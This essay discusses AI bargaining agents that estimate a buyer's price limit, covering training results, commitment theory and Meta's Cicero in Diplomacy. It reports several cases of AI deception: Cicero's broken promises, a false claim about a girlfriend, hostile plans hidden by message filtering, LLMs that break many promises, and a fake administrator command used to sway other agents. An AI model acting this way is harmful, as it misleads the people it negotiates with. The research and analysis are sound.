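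This evidence only partly applies to the dealer's agent. The informed sellers had a list of priorities but no estimate of the buyer's limit, and price made up just 17% of the buyer's score. Both sides' instructions also stressed reaching a deal, which may have made the sellers more generous. A developer can also avoid the problem by having ordinary software choose the price with the offer rule and leaving the language model to write the message.

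If higher opening offers lead to higher final prices, an estimate of Dana's limit may be most useful when the agent is choosing its opening offer.

### Learning the limit by haggling

A seller can also find a buyer's limit without estimating it first, by starting with a high price and lowering it. In the 0-to-100 case, suppose the seller asks for 80, then 60, 40 and 20, and each buyer accepts the first price within their limit. The seller earns 40 on average, slightly more than it would by knowing which quarter of the range each buyer's limit falls in. This fails if buyers expect the next cut and wait for it.

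*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 15,000 negotiations between five models released in 2025. The most successful seller, OpenAI's o3, opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price faster than they did. Despite its high opening price, it closed 95.6% of the negotiations in which a deal could benefit both sides, and took an average of 77% of the surplus in the deals it closed.

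The share o3 took depended on the buyer. It took 88.4% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the buyer that conceded fastest, and 67.7% from another copy of itself. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues describe this as price discrimination, with o3 discovering what each buyer would pay, but they did not measure o3's predictions about its buyers. A seller that started with a high price and lowered it on a fixed schedule would also have charged more to buyers that conceded quickly, without predicting anything.

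### What training changes

The same researchers then trained two smaller models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, to bargain better. In the first stage, the models learned to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1. This roughly doubled their share of the surplus in most conditions. As a seller facing GPT-4.1, the 8-billion-parameter model increased its share from 32.5% to 60.6%. Its deal rate fell by about ten percentage points, but it still earned much more overall.

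After imitation, the larger model conceded too little. As a seller against GPT-4.1, it closed only 49.3% of the deals that could benefit both sides, down from 97.3%. Its larger share of each deal did not make up for the lost sales.

The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model negotiates many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. The larger model's deal rate as a seller rose to 99%, but its share fell back to 40.2%, close to the 39.4% it had before any training. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which gave a model nothing for the outcome if it walked away, even when no good deal was possible. Closing a deal could earn something, so the models learned to close. A model could also earn up to 1.5 of the 2.5 available points without getting a good price, by using the software correctly and making consistent offers.

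Other projects that tied the reward more closely to surplus had better results. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer that got more surplus than leading models over ten times its size. It also did well against stronger sellers that it had not been trained against. *Learning to Sell* (2026) reports similar results for a 30-billion-parameter seller offering several products to several buyers. Before training, general-purpose models tended to settle early and make many deals at the expense of profit. Training made the seller better at working out what each buyer would pay and at getting a high price. These models were larger than those Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues trained, which may also have helped. All of these projects trained their models on simulated negotiations,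 so the gains may be smaller against people.

The reward can be very simple. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller that makes a deal earns

(deal price − cost) / (list price − cost),

up to a fixed cap, and a seller that makes no deal earns zero. For Dana's hatchback, a sale at $11,900 would earn 0.74 and a sale at $10,500 would earn 0.38. Below the cap, the average reward from a final offer is the expected profit in the offer rule divided by a constant, here $3,900. A model trained this way is therefore learning to follow the offer rule, even if nobody tells it to predict the buyer. In that study, the seller also has too few messages to bargain at length with everyone, so it has to find the buyer with the largest budget and push that buyer's price up.

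## What the predicted side can do

An agent that follows the offer rule adjusts its price to what it predicts the buyer will accept. If it predicts that a buyer would refuse a bad price, it has a reason to offer a better one, so a buyer can sometimes gain from being predictable.

In an ultimatum game over $10 with whole-dollar offers, a proposer who predicts every responder perfectly offers $1 to someone who accepts any gain. The proposer offers $4 to someone who rejects anything below $4, because keeping $6 is better than having a lower offer rejected and getting nothing. The second responder gets four times as much without ever having to reject an offer.

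Now suppose the proposer is unsure. It thinks that a responder would accept $1 with probability q and would certainly accept $4. Offering $1 earns $9q on average and offering $4 earns $6, so the low offer earns more only if q is above 2/3. A responder therefore doesn't need to be certain to refuse $1, because any chance of refusal above 1/3 makes that offer worse for the proposer than offering $4. The chance of refusal only has to be above 1/4 for an offer of $2 and above 1/7 for an offer of $3.

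### Better prediction rewards firmness

Suppose that 80% of responders accept anything and 20% reject offers below $4. A proposer that can't tell them apart offers everyone $1, which the firm responders reject, so they get nothing. If more than a third of responders were firm, the proposer would offer everyone $4, including those who would have accepted $1.

If the proposer has a test that labels each responder correctly 70% of the time, the test labels 38 out of 100 responders as firm, of whom 14 are firm and 24 are not. Within this group q is 24/38, or 63%, so the proposer offers all of them $4. It offers everyone else $1. A firm responder gets $4 70% of the time, an average of $2.80. The others get $4 when the test mislabels them and $1 when it doesn't, an average of $1.90.

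| Accuracy of the test | Firm responder's average | Other responders' average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than guessing) | $0 | $1.00 |
| 60% | $0 | $1.00 |
| 70% | $2.80 | $1.90 |
| 90% | $3.60 | $1.30 |
| 100% | $4.00 | $1.00 |

Being firm costs a responder $1 when the proposer is guessing who is firm, and earns an extra $3 when the proposer is always right. Responders who aren't firm do best against a mediocre test that often misclassifies them as firm.

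### The power to bind oneself

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956; reprinted as chapter 2 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, 1960) explains why a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. In one example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. Any price above $16,000 now costs him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who would accept $16,000 rather than lose the sale has to take it.

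The bet is useless if the seller doesn't know about it, and Schelling thought that convincing the other side was often the hard part. An accurate predictor makes this easier, because the buyer doesn't have to prove he will refuse if the agent can forecast it.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player, the simulator, can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn its move in advance. If the simulator gives up so little that it always simulates, the other player in effect moves first and the simulator has to respond. In one of the paper's games, this hurts the simulator. The simulator picks a row and the other player picks a column. The simulator's payoff comes first in each cell.

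| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player always does better with Left, so the row player picks Down. The row player gets 2 and the column player gets 1. With simulation, the column player can pick Right, knowing that the row player will see this and answer with Up. The row player then gets 1 and the column player gets 2, so the row player is worse off for being able to predict.

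Prediction can also help both sides when a lack of trust is preventing a deal. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice could let a company's AI manage her $100,000 of savings, which would earn each side $25,000, but the company might steal the money. She can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI first. In the better equilibrium, the company steals only 7% of the time and Alice checks five times out of six. She gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000, whereas she would probably have walked away without simulation.

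Simulation does not always favour the predicted player. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. Haggling over a car is not zero-sum, because both sides lose if there is no sale. A buyer's refusal puts pressure on the dealer only because the dealer wants to avoid that loss.

### The agent that gives way

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a bargaining game, devised by Vladimir Slepnev, in which a perfect predictor does badly. A human and an AI agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human can't simulate the agent, but knows that it predicts well and responds in its own interest. The human therefore writes 9. The agent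 foresees this and writes 1, because any higher number would earn it nothing.

In the 2011 post, Slepnev called the underlying puzzle "agent simulates predictor". The computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed its original form, a variant of Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. A second box always holds $1,000. In Drescher's variant, the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor and find out whether the million is there. Whatever it finds, taking both boxes then earns $1,000 more than taking the closed box alone. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail, but it understands how such an agent reasons. It therefore expects the agent to simulate it and take both boxes, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets only $1,000.

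An agent can avoid some of these losses by deciding on its responses in advance. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, a researcher who can predict an AI trading agent considers planting a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. He plants it only if he is confident the agent will pay. An agent that waits to decide until the virus is in place will pay, because paying is cheaper by then, so the researcher plants it. If the agent would refuse even then, he has no reason to plant it.

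Philosophers disagree about whether refusing would be rational. Some hold that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it leaves the person better off overall. Wolfgang Schwarz rejects this for a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. He accepts that people who take one box usually leave with $1 million and those who take both usually leave with $1,000. But he thinks taking both is rational, because anyone already standing in front of the boxes gets $1,000 more by doing so. Dana would face a similar conflict if the agent misjudged her and made a final offer of $11,800. Refusing would cost her $200 of surplus, even if being someone who refuses had been useful to her before.

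A dealer can also program its agent to hold firm regardless of what it predicts. Kovařík and colleagues assumed that the simulator always makes its best response to what it learns, but a developer can program an agent to write 5 in Slepnev's game whatever it predicts. A human who knows this gains nothing by writing 9. Likewise, the dealer could forbid its agent to sell the hatchback for less than $11,000, even if the buyer would certainly leave over that price.

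### Can a buyer make herself firm?

People's reactions to unfair offers can change, though people can't easily choose them. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) told some ultimatum-game players that their choices would train an AI proposer. Across five experiments, these players changed their responses so that the AI would learn to make fair offers, even when they could not benefit from the training themselves. The change persisted when they later played without training an AI.

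This firmness may not be strategic. In the follow-up study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), players trained an AI that would later respond to their own or other people's proposals. They could have earned more, both immediately and in the later session, by accepting unfair offers, but they rejected them. The researchers took this as a sign of intuition rather than calculation. An intuitive refusal is harder to fake or adopt on purpose than a calculated one.

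Dana may be less firm with software than with a salesperson. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability and anger* reports that responders reject unfair offers significantly less often when they think they are playing against a computer. An agent that predicts her accurately would take advantage of this. The difference may be smaller when she knows the computer is bargaining for a dealer who will keep the money.

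Bluffing does not help a person against an accurate predictor, because the agent forecasts what the person will do if it calls the bluff. Bluffing may still work against current language models, which gave too much weight to people's announcements in *Words or Deeds*.

If both sides commit to firm positions, they can lose the deal. Schelling imagined two people who each mail a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives. If the offers conflict, neither can give way. People who commit themselves also tend to demand too much. In the one-shot version of the model in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei 2025), players who pay to commit themselves never demand less than the entire surplus. If Dana can't go above $10,250 and the dealer's agent can't go below $11,000, they lose a surplus of $3,000.

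The dealer also has a better reason to stay firm, because a concession to Dana could encourage other customers to ask for the same. Dana buys too rarely to build a reputation. *Fairness versus reason in the ultimatum game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) found that fair offers become established in an evolutionary model if proposers can learn which deals a responder accepted before. The dealer's agent has no such record for Dana. It does have records of similar buyers, so her refusal could lead to better offers for the next person like her, but she would bear the whole loss from refusing and get little of the benefit.

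### What each defence costs

Dana can give the agent less information, for instance by arranging a loan through her own bank so that the dealer doesn't see her income. But she might miss a cheaper loan from the dealer, or a discount if her data would have shown that she couldn't pay much. Most of ZipRecruiter's customers would have paid less under personalised prices. If she also hides how much she values a warranty, the agent may leave it out, even though including it could have made the deal better for both sides.

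She can control the timing of her replies. Since a slow refusal suggests that an offer was tempting, she could answer every message the next morning, whatever she thinks of it. The delay does her no harm if she is in no hurry. If she needs the car by Monday, she has time for only a few exchanges, and another buyer may buy it first.

Varying her concessions helps Dana if the agent relies on a habit, such as her tendency to meet the seller halfway. It doesn't help against an agent that estimates probabilities. *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, makes this point about someone who tries to escape Newcomb's predictor by tossing a coin. If the person will take only the first box with probability p, the predictor puts the million there with the same probability. In the $10 game, too, the proposer needs only q to choose its offer. Random replies will also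 sometimes make Dana refuse a price she would have been happy with.

A rival quote is more reliable because it really lowers the buyer's reservation price, and a better predictor will only be more certain of the new limit. Finding one takes time, however. Suppose one dealer in four would quote her $11,000 for an identical car, and she would otherwise pay $11,800. Asking one more dealer then saves her $200 on average, which is worthwhile if she values the time and trouble of asking at less than that. *Will AI stop us getting ripped off?* (Page, 2026) cites Peter Diamond's result that even small search costs can, under some conditions, let firms charge monopoly prices.

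Without a quote, she can set a limit below $12,000 and try to make it binding, but she has to guess how low the dealer will go. Suppose she thinks its minimum is equally likely to be anywhere from $8,500 to $10,500. If she commits to paying no more than L, and the agent recognises this and sells whenever it can, her expected gain is

(12,000 − L) × (L − 8,500) / 2,000.

Her expected gain is highest, at about $1,530, with a limit of $10,250, which gives her an 87.5% chance of getting the car. A limit of $9,100 would save her more if the deal went through, but the chance of a deal would fall to 30%. Even at $10,250, she has a one-in-eight chance of losing a deal that would have benefited both sides.

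A buyer's limit has to hold whatever the agent says next. If her limit is $10,250, she could borrow only enough to pay that much, or send a final offer and stop reading replies until it expires. Schelling noted that someone who can't receive messages can't be talked out of a commitment. But if she stops reading replies, she would miss any better offer that arrived in the meantime.

A similar rule can protect Dana from complicated packages. In the model from *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026), a responder who can commit to rejecting proposals when she is uninformed gets moderate proposals more often. Dana could refuse any combination of price, loan and warranty that she hasn't had time to check, though she would lose some good packages this way.

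Finally, she can send an agent of her own. Schelling's example is a buyer's representative who has authority to pay $16,000 and can't reach the board for new instructions. Software can hold to a limit without embarrassment or fatigue. But if Dana can raise the limit from her phone, the dealer's agent has a reason to wait until she does. The dealer may also be able to simulate her agent, particularly if anyone can download the model it runs on. Being simulated would help her if her agent is firm and hurt her if it concedes easily. How much she gains also depends on how capable her agent is compared with the dealer's.

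Some dealers may refuse to deal with a car buyer's AI agent. Zach Shefska, whose company CarEdge sells AI negotiation tools to car buyers, said in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* (Kern, 2026) that dealers should have a compelling reason before they deny an authorised agent a price they would give a person. He did not think the law should make every business negotiate with every agent. A human manager may also treat the agent worse than they would treat the buyer. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people made choices that lowered payoffs in all five games when they faced an AI, including when another person had chosen to delegate to the AI.

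## What Diplomacy shows about predicting and negotiating

In 2022 Meta entered an AI agent called Cicero in an online league for Diplomacy, a board game that depends on negotiation. Cicero predicted what the other players would do, wrote to them in ordinary English and scored more than twice their average. Its games show how an agent can use predictions about people to decide what to propose to them. They also led to a dispute about whether Cicero was honest.

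In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power at the start of the twentieth century. A player wins by holding 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Before each turn, the players talk privately in pairs. Then they all write secret orders for their armies and fleets, and the orders take effect simultaneously. Every unit is equally strong, so an attack usually needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another player. Players therefore need allies, but their agreements aren't binding. An ally who promised support can attack instead, and the victim finds out when the players reveal their orders.

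### How Cicero chose its moves

Each turn, Cicero predicted the moves of the other six players from the board and its conversations with them. It planned its best response, turned the plan into messages and discarded any that failed a series of checks. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues trained it on records of 125,261 online games, about 40,000 of which included the players' messages (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Science, December 2022).

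A model that only imitates records of human games makes brittle predictions, because it can pick up chance associations between players' messages and their moves. An agent that learns by playing against copies of itself can instead fail to learn the norms that human allies expect it to follow. One such agent was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy without messages, but did badly in games with several people because it ignored those norms.

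Cicero combined the two approaches. It assumed that players follow human habits but depart from them when something else pays better. The probability of an action a is proportional to

h(a) × exp(u(a)/λ),

where h(a) is the probability that the imitation model gives the action, u(a) is the action's expected payoff, and λ sets how closely the prediction keeps to human habit. This is the policy with the highest expected payoff after a penalty for straying from h, and λ is the size of the penalty. Researchers call the method human-regularised planning.

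Suppose people choose a usual action 70% of the time and a rarer one 30% of the time, and the usual action has a value of 1 and the rarer one a value of 2. When λ is 1, their weights are 0.7 × e¹ = 1.90 and 0.3 × e² = 2.22, so their probabilities are 46% and 54%.

| λ | Usual action (payoff 1) | Rarer action (payoff 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 32% |
| 1 | 46% | 54% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 98.5% |

Each player's payoff depends on what the others do, so Cicero repeated the calculation many times. Each time, it calculated how each player would respond to the current forecast of everyone else's moves, then averaged that response into the forecast.

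For its own move, Cicero set λ at only 0.003 and picked the action with the greatest weight. In the example, it would take the rarer action if that action's expected value were just 0.0026 higher than the usual one's. Cicero therefore chose its own moves almost entirely by expected value, even though it predicted that other players would behave much like people.

This method also helped Cicero decide how far to trust a promise. A promise changed what the imitation model expected a player to do, and Cicero then adjusted the forecast if breaking the promise would give that player a better payoff. It did not try to detect lies during play. In one position, Cicero, playing France, offered to stop fighting England. When England agreed to withdraw if France's fleet did the same, Cicero put the chance of a withdrawal at 85%, pulled its fleet back and began moving its armies away from the coast.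 When England instead asked France to move its armies out of Kiel and Holland too, Cicero pulled back the fleet but kept the armies where they were.

A dealer's agent could treat Dana's statements the same way. Suppose she writes that $11,000 is her final offer, and a model that imitates earlier buyers gives a 20% chance that she would accept $11,400. The agent thinks her limit is $11,900, so accepting would gain her $500 and refusing would gain her nothing. If λ is also $500, the weights are 0.2 × e = 0.54 for accepting and 0.8 for refusing, and the forecast chance that she accepts rises to 40%. The right λ would have to come from data on real buyers. If it is too low, the agent will expect people to accept any offer that leaves them a dollar better off, but people often refuse such offers in the ultimatum game.

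### From a plan to a message

Cicero based each message on the move it intended to make that turn and a move for the player it was writing to. It chose the other player's move by considering only those it thought the player might plausibly make and picking the one that was best for Cicero. What Cicero asked for therefore depended on its prediction, much as the price a dealer's agent asks depends on its estimate of Dana's limit.

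A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, small by current standards, wrote candidate messages to fit these moves. Some filters removed nonsense, and another removed messages that clashed with the plan. A further filter predicted how everyone would act after each message, and removed messages that would make Cicero's planned move less valuable. This is a short-range version of the opponent simulation that some negotiating agents use, because it considered only the effect on the current turn. In tests on 127 situations, experts compared messages that passed this filter with messages it rejected, and 62% of the time they preferred the ones that passed, so the filter helped modestly.

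### Forty games against people who did not know

Cicero played 40 games in the league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. Seven equally skilled players would each average 14.3%. Among the 19 participants who played at least five games, Cicero came second.

The league disclosed on its website that it took part in AI research and that some kinds of game included AI agents, but it did not tell Cicero's opponents that they were playing one. In *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Brown, Dinan and colleagues say this was because they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and because they expected players who knew about it to treat it differently. In an earlier experiment without messages, several players had tried to identify the AI agent to attack it. After the league games,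 the researchers told everyone involved and asked for consent before publishing anyone's conversations.

No message sent during the games suggested that a player had noticed Cicero was a bot. After a game, one player said that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot. Players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, which probably helped Cicero by leaving them little time to wonder about an odd message.

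### The dispute over honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They designed it to write about the move it actually planned to make. In 126 test situations, experts judged 93% of its messages consistent with its plan, even before filtering.

*AI Deception* (2023), a survey by Park and colleagues, disputes this description. It accuses Cicero of "premeditated deception", meaning that Cicero made commitments it never intended to keep. In one game, Cicero broke an agreement by attacking Russia and then offered an excuse. It also led one player to believe that it had a girlfriend, which may have made it seem more human and trustworthy. The survey attributes one victory, in which Cicero held more than twice the runner-up's territory, partly to repeated deception. Park and colleagues chose these cases to show what Cicero could do,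 so the cases don't show how often it deceived people.

Cicero's design allowed it to break promises and make false statements. It revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so a promise could be true when sent and out of date a minute later. It based messages about future turns on a model of what people usually do next, so it could promise help next year without having planned any. Checking messages against planned moves also could not catch false statements about things outside the game, such as a girlfriend.

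Cicero could also mislead by saying nothing, as Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop it, describes in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). When Cicero planned to attack an ally, its candidate messages revealed the attack, so the filter that protected its payoff rejected them all and Cicero sent nothing. If it still needed the player afterwards, it often wrote that it hadn't seen their message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra thinks it learned this excuse from people, who often use it after not replying. Players tended to accept the excuse the first time and keep cooperating.

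Moves can mislead as well. Meta's Diplodocus played a version of Diplomacy without messages. In one game it entered Zijlstra's territory early, then repeatedly ordered its units to support his. These orders served no tactical purpose and looked like an offer of friendship. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately attacked. A rule against false statements would not have applied, because Diplodocus made no statements.

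Part of the disagreement is about what counts as deception. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) judges a system by what it leads others to believe, whatever its developers intended. It classifies Cicero as deceptive because the filtering concealed hostile plans. Cicero looks much better if the test is whether its statements matched its current plan, but a player about to lose a province has more reason to care about what Cicero led them to believe.

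### Tactics or talk

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues measured how often Cicero broke its word, and whether it won by communicating or by playing better moves. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. This time the players knew a bot was present, recorded their intended moves before talking, and marked messages they thought were lies.

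Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally skilled. The average number of supply centres at the end of a game is a better guide to its skill, and Cicero's average was higher than people's for each of the seven powers. As Austria, Cicero averaged 7.9 and people averaged 1.0, but as Italy their averages were almost equal.

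| Sender and receiver | Messages with a broken commitment | Messages the receiver thought were lies | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 0.76% | 14.4% | 10.9% |
| Person to a person | 1.5% | 7.1% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | not measured | 8.6% |

Cicero broke commitments, by agreeing to a move and then not making it, about half as often as people did with each other, yet people suspected it of lying twice as often. People were generally poor at detecting lies. In 2,276 messages between people, they correctly identified only five lies. They said about 5% of their messages to Cicero were deliberate lies, compared with about 2% of their messages to each other.

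The rates of broken commitments are rough. Software extracted the promised moves from the messages, and about half of the cases it flagged were false alarms. It also missed deception by silence and betrayals of alliances that involved no specific move. The figures suggest that Cicero broke promises about particular moves no more often than people did, but they do not refute Park and colleagues, whose examples include kinds of deception the software could not detect.

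Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero to find out how much talking helped. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Some of the talking copies had full use of language, some could send only messages about moves, and some sent random messages from old games. Messages about moves added an estimated 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, a difference that could easily be chance, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

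Cicero's strength therefore seems to have come mostly from its moves, although talk may matter more between people than between copies of one program. Prediction may still have been important, because even the silent copies could predict the others from the board in all of these games.

### Language models at the board

Cicero needed years of human games and a purpose-built planner, but by 2025 general-purpose language models could play the full game without either. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave models a written description of the board and a list of legal moves, and let them exchange messages before each turn. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score, 41.2, followed by Kimi K2 at 40.6.

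When the researchers removed the messages, o3's lead over Kimi K2 grew from 0.65 points to 3.1. Other players had stayed on good terms with o3 even as it grew stronger, and the researchers suggest that this made o3 less likely to take its allies' territory. Sellers in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* showed a similar weakness by giving away too much of what they knew the buyer wanted.

The researchers also tracked promises by four models over eight games each. The models broke between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi K2) of their promises. They broke promises to stay out of a conflict least often, at 10% to 30%, and broke 60% to 78% of their promises to join an attack or support another unit. These rates can't be compared with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages, including the majority that contained no promise. The models' rates also overstate deception, because a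 failure to act counted as a broken promise and 6% to 14% of the models' orders were invalid. Some models may have tried to help and written the order wrongly.

Some models appear far more willing to betray than others. The developers reported on Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy* page that, among 18 models, o3 won by lying and backstabbing, while Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone even when it was losing. This is an informal impression from people promoting the project. It is also hard to reconcile with the suggestion that o3 was too loyal to its allies, although o3 faced different opponents in the two cases.

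In another experiment, a model playing Turkey had one round of messages to win over six hostile players, all run by the small model Mistral-Small. Lies and sincere apologies worked more often than reasoning or appeals to fairness. A fake command from an administrator worked best, improving relations in 31% of attempts, compared with 11% for lies. Obeying such commands may be a weakness peculiar to Mistral-Small, and a person would be unlikely to do it. The risk is greater for a buyer who sends her own agent, because the dealer's agent could try to give it orders.

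Instructions changed how the models played. Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten as France, up from three, after the researchers told it in increasingly forceful terms to attack. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) reviews research which found that a prompt can turn a cooperative negotiator into an adversarial one without retraining. A dealer could therefore make an off-the-shelf model bargain harder just by rewriting its instructions. All these results come from models released by 2025, and newer ones may play better or keep more of their promises.

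### From the board to the car lot

Cicero's method would work in a sale with few changes. After choosing a price, a dealer's agent could write several messages and drop any that it predicted would make Dana less willing to pay. It would drop a message admitting that the hatchback had stood unsold for three months, but every message she did receive could still be true. Brown and colleagues noted that in Diplomacy any manipulation concerns plans in a board game, but that one could imagine the same technology being used to defraud someone of money. They called for more research before anyone used it in the real world.

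Anyone who plays Diplomacy expects betrayal and consents to play on those terms, though Carter (2026) reports in *Six Hours as a Weekend Dictator* that some in the game's professional scene believe the best players can win without lying. Dana has not agreed to such terms, so the fact that Cicero's opponents tolerated deception does not help to decide which standards of conduct a negotiating agent should follow with her.

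Commitments also work differently in Diplomacy, where a player can rely on a promise only as far as the other player has reasons to keep it. Dana and the dealer can sign a contract that a court will enforce, so a broken promise about the price is less of a risk to her than a false statement before she signs, such as a claim that another buyer is coming at five.

Cicero also had a strategic reason to be truthful, which a car dealer's agent may lack. Zijlstra explains that a Diplomacy player has to lie sparingly, because each lie makes the victim less trusting for the rest of the game. Dana buys cars so rarely that a lie that gets her to sign does the dealer little harm, unless she complains publicly or takes legal action.

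The game is also weak evidence about reservation prices. Every Diplomacy player can see the whole board and knows what the others are trying to win, so the main thing to predict is their next move. Cicero never had to estimate a private limit like Dana's $12,000. There are only 34 supply centres, so players can eventually gain them only by taking them from each other, while a car sale can leave both sides better off. Dana can also walk away from a dealer she distrusts, but a Diplomacy player who stops answering Cicero still has to deal with Cicero's armies.

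## What experiments with people and AI agents found

Trading experiments in which each side has a private value for the goods are closer to Dana's purchase than Diplomacy is. To measure how prediction alone affects prices, researchers could randomly assign each person to haggle with one of two versions of an agent, identical except that only one has an estimate of the person's limit. The differences in average price and in the number of failed deals would be the effect of the estimate.

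Some large experiments compared people with language models that played the same game separately, and others gave one side a more capable model. A more capable model may predict its counterpart better, but it may also be better at arithmetic, following instructions and choosing an opening price. These experiments can therefore show that better agents get better prices, but not how much of the advantage comes from prediction.

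### The same game for people and machines

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people in the United States trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and $1. Someone who valued blue chips at 20 cents could sell them to someone who valued them at 90 cents, and both would gain. The players took turns to propose a total of nine swaps, and the other two each accepted or declined. Everyone earned $4 plus the amount their chips had gained in value in one of two games.

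The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of language-model agents, which ran on GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro (both from 2024), and to groups of Bayesian agents, which were programs written specially for this game. They never mixed the groups, so no person traded with a machine.

The Bayesian agent follows the same offer rule as the dealer's agent, but uses its gain from a swap instead of the dealer's profit. Suppose there are only two colours and the agent values a red chip at 90 cents. Offering ten green chips for ten red ones would gain it $4.00, and at least one of the other two players would accept 69% of the time, for an average gain of $2.77. Offering nine green for ten red would gain it $4.50 with a 63% chance of acceptance, for an average gain of $2.82, so it offers nine. If both players refuse, it rules out that either of them values a red chip below 45 cents,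 and its best next offer rises to ten green chips for eight red.

Across three versions of the game, the Bayesian groups achieved 74–80% of the largest total gain possible, compared with 54–69% for people and GPT-4o and 42–45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. People and GPT-4o had similar results in the three-colour game, at 59% and 62%, but they traded differently. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and other copies of the same model usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, and the other agents often refused.

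These percentages are group totals. All three players in a group used the same method, so the Bayesian agents did not gain at the expense of someone who predicted less well. Their success suggests that prediction can help traders find swaps that benefit both sides, as knowing each other's tastes helped Bill and Jack in Nash's example. The results don't show who would gain if only one of the three could predict.

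The experiment also does not isolate prediction as the cause. The Bayesian agents calculated without mistakes and accepted every swap that left them better off, while people sometimes turned down a profitable one. Comparing the agent with a copy that never updated its beliefs would separate these causes. The agent might also do worse against people, because it assumes that others accept any gain, however small, and many responders in the ultimatum game reject small offers.

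Shah and colleagues also tested people and machines separately. They compared the human pairs in the house sale with four small OpenAI models, each playing both buyer and seller in 100 negotiations. The two sides had $10,000 of surplus to divide.

| Who bargained | Median price | Seller's share of the surplus at that price |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% |
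| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% |

Sellers running on three of the models often revealed the lowest price they would accept, despite instructions not to. That can't fully explain the low prices, because GPT-4.1-nano's sellers did this too and still got the best price of the four models.

The models also took little account of bargaining power. In another set of negotiations, the researchers varied each side's outside option and how urgently it needed a deal. With the full description of the house, GPT-4.1-mini settled at a median of $232,500 whether the seller's position was strong or weak. GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000, the most the buyer could pay, even when the buyer was in the stronger position.

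In the original sale, people's most common tactic was to ask questions and listen to the answers. This made up 30% of their tactics that the researchers identified, compared with less than 5% for every model. So the models made little effort to learn about the other side, but the experiment can't show what they would have gained by doing so, because no version gave one side better information about the other.

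### When one side has the better model

Shah and colleagues concluded that bargaining ability does not improve with better models, but their evidence is weak because they tested only four small models. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *The Automated but Risky Game*. They tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the larger versions got better prices both as buyers and as sellers.

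In the main experiment, nine models bargained with one another over cars, electronic devices and property. The buyer and seller both saw the list price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew the budget. The budgets ranged from 20% above the list price to 20% below the wholesale cost, where the right outcome was no deal.

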